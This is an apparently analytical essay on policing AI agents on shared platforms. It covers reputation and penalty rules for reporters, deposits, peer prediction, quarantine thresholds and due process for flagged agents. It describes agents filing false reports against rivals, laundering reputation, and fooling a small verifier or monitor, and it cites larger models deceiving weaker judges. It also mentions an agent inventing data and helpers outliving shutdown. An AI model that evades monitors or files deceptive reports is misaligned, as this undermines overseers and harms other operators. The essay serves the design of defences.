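A platform may ignore a true report because the reporter has a low reputation. If the reporter with a reputation of 0.375 later witnesses a real theft, the platform won't investigate until another agent also complains.

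### Reputation laundering

Reputation laundering means filing valid reports to offset false ones. If valid and false reports carry equal weight, a reporter can keep a reputation at least as good as a newcomer's indefinitely, as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false. If false reports carry more weight, the limit falls to one in seven. With escalating penalties, no fixed share of false reports is sustainable, because each false report lowers the reporter's reputation more than the last.

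The next table shows how many valid reports a reporter needs to keep a newcomer's reputation.

| False reports | Equal weights | Asymmetric weights | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

Valid reports can take very little effort to make. The importer's 60 accurate reports about late delivery confirmations would offset 30 false reports of theft under equal weights, 10 under asymmetric weights and 4 under escalating penalties. A platform can make it harder to offset false reports this way by giving little or no credit for reports of trivial breaches.

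Escalating penalties eventually ruin the reputation of any reporter that makes mistakes at a steady rate, even an honest one. By its 120th report, a monitor that is right 95% of the time has been right 114 times and wrong 6 times, but it needs 126 valid reports to make up for six mistakes. Unless it becomes more accurate, it soon permanently loses the ability to trigger checks on its own. The simulations lasted at most 15 rounds, so this problem had little time to appear.

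The platform could count false reports only among a reporter's latest 50. A reporter with three false reports among them could still trigger checks, and that allowance would usually be enough for the honest monitor. But a launderer could also file three false reports in every 50 indefinitely. The platform has to tolerate some abuse if it wants to keep reporters that are occasionally wrong.

### What the simulations found

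Ye and Steinhardt compare the rules using normalised AUC (area under the curve), the same score they used for removing agents on any report. The curve plots the share of guilty agents removed against the share of innocent agents removed as a simulation goes on. If the platform removed agents at random, the two shares would rise together along a diagonal line. Normalised AUC is the area under the rule's curve divided by the area under the diagonal, over the same range of innocent agents removed.

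Suppose a population has equal numbers of guilty and innocent agents, and a rule steadily removes two guilty agents for every innocent one until 80% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent are gone. The area under its curve is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, so its score is 2. A rule can score high and still miss most offenders, since one that removed 5% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent would score 5.

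| Setting and type of bad agent | Remove on report | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, bad training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, abuse hinted at | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, bad training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
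| Chatbots, told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, abuse hinted at | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, bad training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, abuse hinted at | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
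| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No rule was best in every case. Checking reports first worked better than removing agents as soon as they were reported in 11 of the 12 cases and tied in the other, even with such a small verifier.

Backfire came first in five cases, more than any other rule, and in all five the bad agents' instructions told them to abuse reports or hinted at it. Such agents file many false reports, each of which gives the platform a chance to remove them. But with badly trained chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than chance and the lowest score of any rule. It also removes good agents that make honest mistakes or whose true reports the verifier rejects. By the end of the marketing contest with agents told to win at all costs, Backfire had removed about as many guilty agents as EscRepVote, but roughly twice as many innocent ones.

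EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases, and its lowest score was 1.77. A platform rarely knows what kind of bad agents it has, so this consistency is more useful than Backfire's occasional high scores. EscRepVote also used less compute on verification than Checked in eight cases, though it used 71% more in one.

The ranking is less certain than "11 of 12" suggests. Ye and Steinhardt ran each case eight times. When they ran EscRepVote four times per case with the same settings, in a separate test of the penalty factor, its score for chatbots told to win at all costs was 3.13 instead of 3.93, which would have put it fourth in that row. They also report no results for asymmetric weights without escalation, so we can't tell how much of EscRepVote's advantage comes from the escalation.

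The simulations also provide little evidence about deterrence. Agents saw a list of banned agents each round but weren't told who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had checked, so a reporter could hardly learn that false reports were reducing its influence. The scores mostly measure how well each rule filters out bad reports, and don't show whether a known penalty would stop liars or silence honest agents.

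In theory, reputation should make the deterrence dilemma easier to solve when a rival expects to report again, because losing influence hurts the rival more than it hurts an honest agent. The rival gives up future removals worth 10 each, while the honest agent gives up valid reports worth 1 each. A rival that needs only one report isn't deterred. If the haulier is the importer's only serious competitor, the importer may not care about its reputation as a reporter after the haulier has gone.

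### Fresh identities

A rival can also escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. Under EscRepVote, a reporter whose only report was false has a reputation of 2/6, or 0.33, while a new account starts at 0.67. If accounts are free, the rival benefits from replacing its account after every failed report.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a model where participants meet at random, can cooperate or cheat, and can return under a new name after cheating. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established participants sometimes treat them badly until they have a good record, which puts cheaters who start again at a disadvantage.

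This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does much better in a large population if participants can freely take new names and occasionally make mistakes. If a share α of participants leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the dues reduce the benefit of full cooperation by a fraction α / (2 − α), which is about 5% when a tenth leave each round.

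A platform could start new reporters at a reputation of 0.33, so that they can't trigger a check alone. This would burden honest first-time reporters, and an agent that witnesses one theft may never have another reason to report. It also wouldn't stop a rival with two free accounts, whose combined reputation would reach the threshold for a check.

The platform could charge for accounts instead. If a false report from a disposable account has a 20% chance of winning 10, it is worth 2 on average, so the fee would have to be more than 2. An honest agent that values its report at 1 wouldn't pay that much just to file it, but the fee would be negligible for a haulier that opens an account to book thousands of deliveries. It therefore makes sense to let a single account trigger checks only if its owner already uses it for real business. A public hotline can't do this, because it is meant for agents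 that have no account with it.

Friedman and Resnick instead propose giving each person only one identifier per community. A trusted intermediary confirms that the applicant hasn't had one before, then cryptographically signs the new identifier without seeing it. The holder builds a reputation under a pseudonym that even the intermediary can't trace. On the freight platform, this would give the importer one reporting record without exposing honest reporters to retaliation. The identifier would have to belong to the operator, since an operator can start any number of agents. An operator might still get several identifiers through other companies.

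### Deposits

The platform can make the reporter pay a deposit in advance and return it unless the verifier finds the report false. The platform then doesn't have to find the owner of an abandoned account to collect a penalty, and the target doesn't have to sue, as it does under US copyright law. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit needs a central authority to decide when someone forfeits it, which they regard as a disadvantage on the internet because people there often distrust such authorities. A platform with a verifier already has a central authority.

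The main objection to deposits is that they favour the rich. Friedman and Resnick make the same objection to entry fees, using an example in which wealthy participants care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. At that ratio, a deposit must be 250 for its loss to hurt a wealthy rival by 2.5. Losing it would hurt a poor agent by 250, so a poor but honest agent that values a valid report at 1 would have to be 99.6% sure the report was valid before making it. A smaller deposit would let poor agents report but wouldn't deter the wealthy rival.

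This objection is weaker when the rival wants money. If a false report would win the importer $1,000 of loads and fools the verifier 20% of the time, a deposit of just over $250 would make it lose money on average for large and small firms alike. But the deposit would still hurt honest reporters, since a small operator may not have $250 to spare.

The platform could ask for a deposit only from reporters that compete with the target. The importer would then have to risk $250 to report the haulier, while a customer with a missing parcel could report the haulier without a deposit. This is probably the fairest version, but the importer could avoid the deposit by getting a customer's agent to file the report.

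### Peer prediction

Deposits and reputation both depend on a verifier to decide which reports are true. Peer prediction is designed to reward honesty without a verifier, by comparing what different reviewers report.

Paying reviewers simply for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Suppose two reviewers independently examine an agent, each with the example monitor's error rates, and one agent in a hundred is guilty. When one reviewer finds a problem, the agent is still probably innocent, so the other reviewer has only a 19.5% chance of finding a problem too. If the platform pays for agreement, the reviewer that found the problem will usually earn more by not reporting it.

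Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, reward prediction instead. The platform takes the first reviewer's report and calculates how likely the second is to find a problem: 19.5% if the first reported one, and 5.05% if it didn't. It then scores the first reviewer by the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the second reviewer's actual report. For a reviewer that found a problem, the expected scores are:

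- If it reports the problem: 0.195 × ln 0.195 + 0.805 × ln 0.805 = −0.49
- If it hides the problem: 0.195 × ln 0.0505 + 0.805 × ln 0.9495 = −0.62

The honest report scores better, even though the second reviewer will probably disagree with it. The platform can add a constant so that reviewers don't lose money on average.

Miller and colleagues point out that the platform can also multiply the scores to outweigh a conflict of interest. In this example, a reviewer that found nothing would lose only about 0.09 by inventing a problem, so the platform would have to multiply every score by about 113 to outweigh a removal worth 10. An honest reviewer that found nothing would then lose about 337 whenever the other reviewer found a problem, a risk few operators would accept.

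The main objection to peer prediction is that it can reward lies that reviewers agree on. Honesty is a reviewer's best strategy only if it expects the others to be honest. If both reviewers always report that nothing is wrong, each scores −0.05, which is higher than the average of −0.22 if both tell the truth. This can happen without the reviewers having met. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that reviewers who earn money for agreeing can drift towards giving the same answer whatever they see.

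Later schemes are designed to reward honesty more than any other strategy. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) achieves this in some settings. But *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that, for a large class of schemes, at least one strategy in which reviewers agree to swap labels is rewarded at least as well as honesty. If reviewers all called guilty agents innocent and innocent agents guilty, their reports would predict each other just as well as honest reports do.

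*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that reviewers can avoid the effort of careful review and still agree with each other by using an easy cue. Students who grade each other's essays could all go by length, and agents could all go by how confident an accusation sounds. The paper proves that when such cues exist, no scheme that relies only on reviewers' reports, without knowing how their observations are distributed, can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward.

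People do exploit these weaknesses. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports an online experiment in which participants in a peer prediction game learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Without peer prediction payments, most participants consistently told the truth. Other experiments have had better results, but adding such a scheme to a platform whose reporters are mostly honest could make them less honest.

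Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend spot checks instead. A trusted person reviews a random sample of cases. For those cases, the platform pays each reviewer according to how closely its judgement matches the trusted person's, and for the rest it pays a fixed amount. Reviewers gain nothing by coordinating, because their pay doesn't depend on each other's judgements. The researchers prove that spot checks alone give stronger incentives than spot checks combined with peer prediction, and that fewer checks are needed, under a condition met by all the peer prediction schemes they examined. A similar system worked well over three years in a large university class.

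### When false reports fool the verifier

If false reports usually fool the verifier, a larger penalty is a poor solution. At a success rate of 80%, the penalty has to be 40, and an honest reporter has to be 98% sure before reporting.

When a verifier accepts a false report, it also raises the liar's reputation. With equal weights, a reporter that always lies can keep its reputation at a newcomer's level if it fools the verifier more than two-thirds of the time; asymmetric weights raise that threshold to 86%. Escalating penalties eventually catch the liar unless it succeeds every time, but they also punish honest reporters whenever the verifier rejects a true report.

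A guilty agent could take advantage of this by making its conduct look innocent to the verifier. Every honest agent that reported it would then lose reputation and, under Backfire, its place. The penalty for false reports would protect the offender from the agents most likely to expose it.

Ye and Steinhardt did not simulate attacks on the verifier, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target it directly. The verifier has 0.6 billion parameters, while the agents run on an 80-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion at a time. The verifier reads the reporter's reason, and a confident false claim can mislead much stronger judges.

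A judge can do badly when the agents it assesses are much larger and try to deceive it. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), small models judged the answers of larger ones, some of which had been told to deceive. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores were less accurate than guessing for identifying the honest models.

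Qiu and colleagues then used the small model for peer prediction instead. It estimated how likely one model's answer was, first without another model's answer and then with it. The more the second model's answer helped, the higher that model scored. This still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the one scoring them, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew. The small model can score answers without being able to tell which are right, because the scores depend only on how much each answer helps to predict the others.

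This is encouraging for a platform without a strong verifier, but the questions were about subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, not misconduct. Qiu and colleagues also leave collusion as an open problem. If the importer used three accounts to make the same claim about the haulier, each report would help to predict the other two.

Human spot checks are a safer way to support a weak verifier. Suppose a person rechecks a random half of the reports that the verifier upholds, before the platform removes anyone, and always recognises the false ones. The share of false reports that succeed falls from 20% to 10%. The penalty can then fall from 2.5 to 1.1, and an honest reporter needs to be only 53% sure instead of 71%. The person should also recheck some of the reports that the verifier rejected, or the platform won't notice when it is punishing honest reporters.

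## When to restrict an agent before the facts are known

Checking a report takes time, and an agent that is stealing data may finish before the check is complete. A platform therefore sometimes has to choose between restricting an agent that may be innocent and leaving a possibly guilty one unrestricted.

### Quarantine and punishment

Punishment should wait for a finding of guilt, but quarantine can come earlier because it depends on what an agent might do next, and an agent can be dangerous without being guilty of anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such a case from the AI Village. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list. The Village banned o3 only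 after months of similar inventions. It could have restricted o3 much earlier without showing that o3 meant any harm.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, and these rules treat misconduct and malfunction differently. Misconduct leads to sanctions that escalate from a warning to limits on activity, then loss of privileges, and finally a ban. A malfunctioning agent goes into quarantine instead. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but the quarantine doesn't bring it closer to a ban.

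The platform examines the pattern of an agent's errors to tell malfunction from misconduct. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that depend systematically on the quality of the content suggest bad intent. This test can fail because some bugs are also systematic, as when a monitor flags every new backup program as theft, and because a saboteur can add random errors to make its behavior look like a malfunction.

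Johnson tested parts of the system in a simulation of 100 agents, which belonged to seven behavioural classes.

| Class | Behaviour | Share, moderate test | Share, hostile test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Votes according to the true quality of the content | 40% | 25% |
| Lazy | Approves everything | 15% | 10% |
| Malicious | Manipulates votes | 10% | 20% |
| Broken | Fails now and then, without bad intent | 10% | 10% |
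| Strategic | Exploits the rules selectively | 10% | 15% |
| Sycophantic | Agrees with the voter who has the highest reputation | 10% | 10% |
| Adaptive | Builds trust, then exploits it | 5% | 10% |

Johnson counts a sanction at the second level or above as a false positive if the agent was honest or broken, and argues that three features limit how often this happens. First, quarantine keeps broken agents away from the sanctions. Second, the platform judges violations over a window of 50 rounds, so a brief fault is unlikely to lead to a serious sanction. Third, the platform retroactively corrects a punished agent's label if someone finds that the agent was broken.

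The argument about the window works only if violations have to persist to trigger a sanction. If the platform just counts them, a longer window makes false positives more likely. Suppose three violations trigger a sanction and an honest agent errs in 2% of rounds. The agent makes at least three errors in about 8% of 50-round windows, but in only about 0.1% of 10-round windows. The later correction shortens a wrongful sanction but doesn't prevent it.

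Johnson calls the argument for this bound informal and gives no value for the limit. The simulation doesn't support the bound either. Johnson reports false positive rates of 3.3% in the moderate test and 6.8% in the hostile one, but also reports that no agent in any run reached even the first level of sanctions. If the rates counted sanctions against innocent agents, both would be zero. Switching off the sanctions left both rates unchanged, and a version without any governance scored 4.2% and 5.1%, so the rates must measure something else.

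The quarantine can also end unfairly. If nobody repairs the agent in time, it moves on to the sanctions. Johnson's reason is that permanently broken agents would waste reviewers' time, but an innocent agent has nothing to repair. The haulier's agent could therefore be punished for a fault it never had. A fairer rule would release the agent if the time runs out without a finding against it.

### A threshold for acting on an unproven report

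Let p be the probability that the accused agent is guilty, C the cost of restricting an innocent agent, and H the harm that the restriction prevents if the agent is guilty. Restricting the agent has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × H. The platform should restrict the agent if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which means

p > C / (C + H)

In the monitor example, a flagged agent had a 16% chance of being guilty. If H is 20 and C is 1, the threshold is about 5%, so the platform should restrict the agent even though it is probably innocent. If H is only 2, the threshold rises to about 33%, and the platform should not restrict it.

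H includes only the harm that the restriction can still prevent. The importer's agent reported that the haulier's agent had copied 4,000 addresses, and by then the copying was over. Cutting off the login could only prevent another theft, so H is smaller than the harm alleged.

C can also exceed H. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) present *MI9*, a control system for agents in businesses such as banks. They argue that wrongly halting legitimate work is "often a more costly error" than occasionally missing a step taken out of order. If so, the threshold for restricting an agent over such a violation is above 50%, and the platform should wait until the agent is more likely guilty than not.

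### How a rival can exploit the threshold

The rule assumes that nobody files reports in order to trigger it. Suppose the importer falsely reports the haulier for theft every day for ten days, and filing costs nothing. The platform treats each report like a flag from the monitor. It pauses the haulier's agent for a day at a cost of 1, investigates, and clears it.

The platform should not have imposed the ten pauses, even though the 16% probability exceeds the 5% threshold for a pause on any single day. Together, the pauses cost the haulier 10, and the harm they could prevent is a single theft worth 20. The threshold for all ten days is therefore 10/30, or 33%, which is higher than the 16% probability.

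The platform's mistake is to ignore the results of its own investigations. Suppose an investigation always clears an innocent agent and wrongly clears one guilty agent in ten. After the first clearance, the odds of guilt fall from 19:99 to 1.9:99, a probability of about 2%. The second report only repeats the first, so it adds no evidence. The probability stays below the threshold, and the platform has no reason to pause the agent again.

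The next table compares several safeguards over the same ten days, assuming that the importer files as often as it needs to.

| Safeguard | Reports that lead to a pause | Days the haulier loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Each pause ends after six hours | 40 | 10 |
| No second pause without new evidence | 1 | 1 |
| At most two days of pauses per month on unproven reports | 2 | 2 |
| The platform compensates the haulier | 10 | 10, with payment |

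A time limit on the restriction achieves little by itself when reports are free, because the importer can file four reports a day instead of one. Barring repeat reports without new evidence works much better, and with both safeguards the haulier loses only six hours. The platform must be able to check the new evidence, which could be another log entry. Otherwise the importer could repeat the accusation from a second account, or change it from theft to fraud.

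The monthly cap would limit the damage from a series of different accusations. However, a guilty agent could have an accomplice file two weak reports against it to use up the allowance, then steal without risking a pause. The cap should therefore not apply once the platform has verified evidence.

Compensation helps the haulier but doesn't stop the importer, which still wins the loads. If the platform pays, it at least has a reason to investigate quickly. The payment should be slightly less than the loss, or the haulier could profit by arranging a false report against itself on a quiet day. Making the reporter pay discourages honest reporters, as a deposit does.

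Johnson proposes similar limits for disputes over content. To prevent "procedural harassment", an agent can file only a limited number of disputes in a given period. Anyone who resubmits rejected content has to wait and then provide new evidence or a substantial revision. No agent in the simulation reached the dispute limit, so its effect is unknown. A rival with several accounts could avoid a limit on each reporter, so the platform should also count how often it has restricted each target.

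The importer can choose an accusation that sounds urgent, so the platform should estimate H from the accused agent's permissions. If the haulier's agent can book loads but can't open customer records, the platform shouldn't pause it over an accusation that it is about to leak those records.

### Restrictions short of full isolation

The threshold is for choosing between one restriction and doing nothing, but a platform usually has several options. It can log the agent's actions more closely, take away one tool, require approval for risky actions, pause the agent, or isolate it fully by revoking its credentials and stopping every program it started. The values in the next table are invented, and those for the pause are the same as before.

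| Restriction | Cost to an innocent agent | Harm prevented if the agent is guilty | Probability of guilt that justifies this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | 0.01 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Loss of one tool | 0.15 | 14 | 1.2% |
| Approval for risky actions | 0.4 | 18 | 6% |
| Pause | 1 | 20 | 23% |
| Full isolation | 2 | 21 | 50% |

A stricter step is justified only if it is expected to prevent more harm than it adds, compared with the step before it. Moving from approval to a pause adds 0.6 of harm if the agent is innocent and prevents another 2 if it is guilty, so a pause is justified only when the chance of guilt is above 0.6 / (0.6 + 2), or 23%. At 16%, a pause is better than doing nothing but worse than requiring approval. Requiring approval also gives the importer less reason to lie, since the haulier can keep booking loads while a person approves its data transfers.

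The right restriction depends on the suspected offence. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that limiting how often an agent can act reduces the damage from a compromised agent but can't prevent a single high-impact action. Such a limit would work against an agent that floods a forum, but an agent stealing data may need only one upload. Requiring a person to approve uploads would stop the theft if the reviewer pays attention. Reid and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, and suggest inserting requests known to be bad to test whether reviewers catch them.

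*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) shows that a mild response can be worthwhile despite frequent false alarms. In its experiment, agents shared clues to identify one character among several. A monitor measured how uncertain each agent was about its next action and restarted the whole game if failure seemed likely. With one model, the success rate rose from 60% to 70% with one restart allowed and to 72% with two. In a sample of 50 alarms with another model, about a quarter had no visible cause. These alarms added some turns, but no agent was removed from the game. The agents were only confused, though, and a restart might do little against a hostile agent, such as one that steals.

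A platform also has to decide who can impose each restriction. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for agents' status. A monitor can raise an alert, and a separate coordinator decides whether to quarantine the agent. A peer can record that another agent seems faulty, but the peer's report appears beside the agent's own account of its health and doesn't replace it. The importer therefore couldn't quarantine the haulier directly. However, the monitor's alert puts the accused agent "under review", which the proposal defines as a suspension. The agent is therefore paused before the coordinator has decided anything, even though closer logging might have been enough.

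### What a pause breaks

A pause also hurts the haulier's customers, who wait for deliveries while their agents wait for confirmations. If three customers each lose as much as the haulier does, C rises from 1 to 4 and the threshold from 5% to about 17%. The monitor's flag, at 16%, would then no longer justify a pause, even if the only alternative were doing nothing.

A pause can also create new grounds for complaint. A paused agent will miss every ten-minute deadline for confirming a delivery, and the importer could then accurately report these breaches. The platform should suspend such deadlines during the pause.

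In finance, stopping an agent can be more dangerous than letting it continue. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has made only one of two trades meant to offset each other. If the platform stops the agent then, its owner faces losses that the second trade would have prevented. One of their four levels of restriction lets an agent finish its current tasks but not plan new ones. The haulier's agent could likewise complete the deliveries already on the road and take no new bookings. This level is a poor choice if the current task is the suspected theft. Wang and colleagues tested their system on 1,033 artificial scenarios but didn't compare the four levels, so it's hard to know how much disruption letting an agent finish its tasks would avoid.

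Stopping an agent may also leave running the helper agents it started to do parts of its job, and it may be the only one keeping track of them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down its helpers, and that each helper have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

A pause affects even more agents if the target is a monitor. Gosmar and colleagues suggest that when a monitor stops working, a coordinator could reduce the permissions of every agent it watches until monitoring resumes. This is sensible after an ordinary crash, but one false report against a monitor could then restrict dozens of agents that nobody had accused. A platform should have a replacement ready before it pauses a monitor.

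### When the agent is fast and dangerous

The best argument for pausing an agent immediately is that some harms happen quickly and can't be undone, while a pause can be reversed. Stolen addresses can't be taken back once someone has seen them, but a haulier wrongly accused of the theft can get its login back and be paid for the lost day. If the theft would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, then pausing is justified when the report has more than about a 0.1% chance of being true. Almost any report would meet that threshold, so checking it first would only give a thief more time.

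If 1% of agents are guilty, a platform that restricts any agent with more than a 0.1% chance of guilt would have to restrict every agent, even those nobody has reported. The platform should then control the dangerous action for all agents, whether or not anyone has accused them. For example, it could hold every bulk transfer of customer data for ten minutes while a monitor checks it. Reid and colleagues recommend similar delays for transactions between organisations, so that people have time to intervene.

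A delay like this burdens each agent slightly, and a rival can't use it to target a competitor. It also leaves less harm for a pause to prevent. If the delay prevents 98% of the harm, H falls from 1,000 to 20 and the threshold returns to 5%.

Platforms can't foresee every dangerous action, so they will sometimes have to act on a report at once. They can then block only the tool involved while they read the log. Johnson's rules for urgent reports are similar. Any agent can report content that seems illegal or immediately harmful. A reviewer quickly assesses the report and, if it is credible, hides the content until a full review. The agent that posted the content can keep working. A reporter whose urgent report proves unfounded loses more reputation than it would for an ordinary dispute.

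A block meant to last ten minutes, while someone reads the log, will last six hours if the report arrives at two in the morning and nobody looks at it until eight. The platform should therefore decide in advance whether a block expires or continues if nobody has reviewed it, and let it continue only if the chance of guilt is high enough to justify blocking the agent all night.

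## What due process for a flagged agent would involve

While a temporary block is in place, the platform has to find out what happened and decide what to do next. Due process is the procedure the platform owes the accused before and after a sanction: notice, evidence, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker and an appeal.

The argument for due process has three premises. Accusers are wrong often enough to matter, a wrongful sanction harms someone with a claim to fair treatment, and a procedure can prevent many of those errors without being too burdensome. If all three are true, whoever imposes the sanction owes the accused a procedure.

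### Objections to the argument

Monitors' errors can still matter even if monitors become very accurate, because an accusation's reliability also depends on how common misconduct is. If developers make agents better behaved and the monitor stays the same, a larger share of its accusations will be false. A better monitor also doesn't prevent a rival agent from making false reports. In some cases, though, the evidence is strong enough that a long hearing is unlikely to change the result, such as when a reliable log shows an agent using a stolen password.

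It's also unclear who has a claim to fair treatment. The operator is the obvious candidate, since it loses money and reputation. The platform might reply that the operator agreed to terms that allow suspension at any time, and that it can start another agent in minutes. That reply is fair if the operator can easily move to another platform, but poor if the operator is a haulier that gets most of its bookings from one platform. The haulier couldn't negotiate the terms, and a new agent is no use if the platform has blocked the haulier's login.

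Users are harmed too, but they usually know nothing about the alleged offence, so a hearing would do little for them. A pharmacy waiting for a delivery, for example, needs a warning early enough to book another lorry. The platform can tell the pharmacy that the haulier is unavailable without repeating the accusation of theft.

Whether the agent can have a claim of its own depends on whether it has interests, which is disputed. Shapira and colleagues make no claims about their agents' moral agency or internal experience, and use "responsibility" only for people and institutions. The argument for due process doesn't depend on this, because the operator's claim is enough. But if agents do have interests, deleting one might be a harm that a refund couldn't repair. Keeping a copy of the agent's memory and settings until the appeal is over would be an easy precaution.

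An agent with interests might also need someone other than its operator to speak for it. If the haulier had given its agent a bad instruction, the haulier might prefer to blame the agent and replace it.

The last premise is the easiest to attack, because a platform with a million agents can't hold a million hearings, and guilty agents can appeal as easily as innocent ones. But most cases don't need a full hearing. The example monitor flags 590 of 10,000 agents, 495 of them innocent. At two hours per case, a person would need 1,180 hours to review them all. If a program first requested the record that authorised each flagged action from the agent's operator, and this cleared 400 of the innocent agents, a person could review the remaining 190 cases in 380 hours. This works only if guilty agents can't forge the record.

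### How much procedure a case needs

American courts often decide how much procedure a government decision requires by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether officials could stop a worker's disability benefits before holding a hearing. The worker, Eldridge, could have a hearing later and would receive back payments if he won. The Court weighed:

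- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court accepted that wrongly stopping benefits could cause hardship, since a final decision took more than a year. But it thought disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to be left with nothing. Most disability decisions relied on doctors' written reports, and the workers could respond to the evidence before their payments stopped. More hearings would also cost money, some of which might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

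The two dissenting judges pointed out that in the meantime Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture, and all of them had to sleep in one bed. Back payments couldn't undo that. Similarly, a platform can give the haulier its login back but may not be able to bring back its customers.

The case also provides some evidence that a quick review is worthwhile. Officials eventually reversed 12.2% of all benefit denials, and about three-quarters of the reversals came at the first stage of review, which typically took two months. A hearing took 10 to 11 months. Recipients could submit new evidence, so a reversal didn't always mean the original decision had been careless.

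A platform can use the test to design a procedure, even though the constitutional rule behind it binds governments and not private platforms. A common objection is that the test treats accuracy as the only benefit of procedure, whereas people also want to be heard. An operator might want to be heard even if a hearing rarely changes the result, so the test probably undervalues hearings slightly.

### Two suspended agents

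Suppose a shopping agent buys groceries for thousands of households, and a competing agent reports it for using fake accounts to collect discounts. Suppose also that a monitor flags another agent for breaking into companies' computer systems. The platform has to decide whether to let each agent respond before suspending it.

The Court gave no formula, but the test roughly means that hearing an agent first is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the hearing plus the expected harm while the platform waits. The amounts below are invented. The chances of guilt, taken from earlier examples, are 5% for a report from a rival when one rival in ten is strategic and 16% for a flag from the monitor. A hearing is assumed to clear 80% of innocent agents.

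| | Shopping agent | Agent suspected of break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is guilty | 5% | 16% |
| Loss from a wrongful suspension | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss that a hearing prevents | $2,280 | $2,016 |
| Cost of the hearing | $100 | $100 |
| Harm during the wait if the agent is guilty | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected harm during the wait | $25 | $160,000 |

The platform should hear the shopping agent before suspending it, but should block the other agent at once.

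Urgency can justify delaying the hearing until after the block, but once the block is in place, waiting does little further harm, so the platform no longer has a reason to skip the hearing. The agent suspected of break-ins should get at least as thorough a hearing before permanent removal as the shopping agent would. Its operator arguably has more at stake, because few companies would hire a firm whose agent had a record of hacking.

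The Court also held that procedures should suit typical cases, not "the rare exceptions". A platform can therefore set one procedure for discount fraud and another for break-ins, without reassessing the burdens for every agent.

### What existing rules require

Platforms already owe some procedure to human and business users. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the *Digital Services Act* (2022). Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a user's content or account to give specific reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to make a non-binding decision.

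A separate EU regulation from 2019 protects businesses that sell to consumers through platforms. A platform must give a business reasons when it suspends the business's account, and usually 30 days' notice before closing the account. The reasons must cover the contents of any third-party complaints that led to the decision.

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary standard that civil society groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021. They call for notice and for an appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision.

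| | Digital Services Act | Platform-to-business rules | Santa Clara Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | By the time the restriction starts | By the time a suspension starts | Yes |
| Information about the reporter | Identity only if strictly necessary | Contents of the complaint | Type of source, usually without names |
| Hearing before a suspension | Not required | Not required | Not required |
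| Internal appeal | Yes, not by automated means alone | Yes, except on small platforms | Yes, to a new person |
| Outside review | Yes, but not binding | Mediation | Encouraged |

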